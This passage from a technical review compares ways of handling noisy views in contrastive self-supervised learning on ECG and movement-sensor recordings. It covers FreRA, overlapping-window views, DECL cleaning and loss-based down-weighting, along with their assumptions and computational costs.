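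The scores are computed without labels, however. They reflect which frequencies help the encoder match a view with its original, and interference can help with this as much as a heartbeat can. FreRA makes its view from the noisy recording, so both views may contain the same interference, and the pair could stay noisy. Tian, Miao and Qian prove that their views keep all the information about the label, but the proof assumes that the noisy frequencies are independent of the label.

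Sharing one set of scores also risks failing to protect the frequencies that identify rare conditions. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) concerns a heart condition whose telltale sign, the delta wave, has some of its energy above 40 Hz. Keeping those frequencies also lets in more noise from muscles and mains electricity. If only one recording in several hundred has the condition, the others provide little training signal for FreRA to protect its frequencies.

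A simpler remedy is to leave the signal's values unchanged. *Learning by Shifting* (Shamba, Bach and Taylor, 2026) uses two overlapping windows as the views, each covering two-thirds of the recording, so the middle third appears in both. Across six datasets, this method averaged 81.5% accuracy, against 78.8% for SimCLR with added noise and scaling and 78.9% for an untrained encoder. On average, training with the standard augmentations therefore did not improve accuracy. On SKODA, a set of movement recordings, SimCLR scored 96.7%, clearly below the untrained encoder's 99.1%. Overlapping windows can still make faulty pairs, since an abnormal beat in the first third of a recording appears in only one view.

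### Changing the views or changing the weights

Down-weighting pairs by their loss history requires little knowledge of the signal, because the engineer only sets two thresholds on the loss. Changing the views requires more knowledge. DECL needs cleaning methods with settings that suit the sensor and the diagnosis, SEANA needs noise of a form that it can imitate, and FreRA needs meaningful content and noise to lie at different frequencies. Even matching the shared region of two image crops requires the coordinates of the overlap.

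DECL's loss also takes much more computation than down-weighting, which stores one running average per recording, or FreRA, which adds one number per frequency. It needs ten cleaned copies and ten noisier copies of each recording. With the recording itself and the extra noisy version for the prediction task, the encoder processes 22 inputs instead of the usual two.

Filtering errors are harder to correct with more data than weighting errors. If a method discounts a good recording by mistake, the encoder learns less from it, but it can still learn the same pattern from other recordings. If a filter removes the ST segment from every positive view, the encoder learns to ignore the ST segment in all recordings, including the clean ones.

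Cleaning works better when the signal is weak but recoverable, because discounting would waste it. When noise has a thousand times the power of the signal, as in the simulated waves, no standard filter is likely to recover much, and discounting the recording is safer. The published results do not show at what noise level the better choice changes. The down-weighting method and DECL were both evaluated on PTB-XL, but the first was measured by ranking scores over 44 diagnoses and the second by accuracy over five categories.
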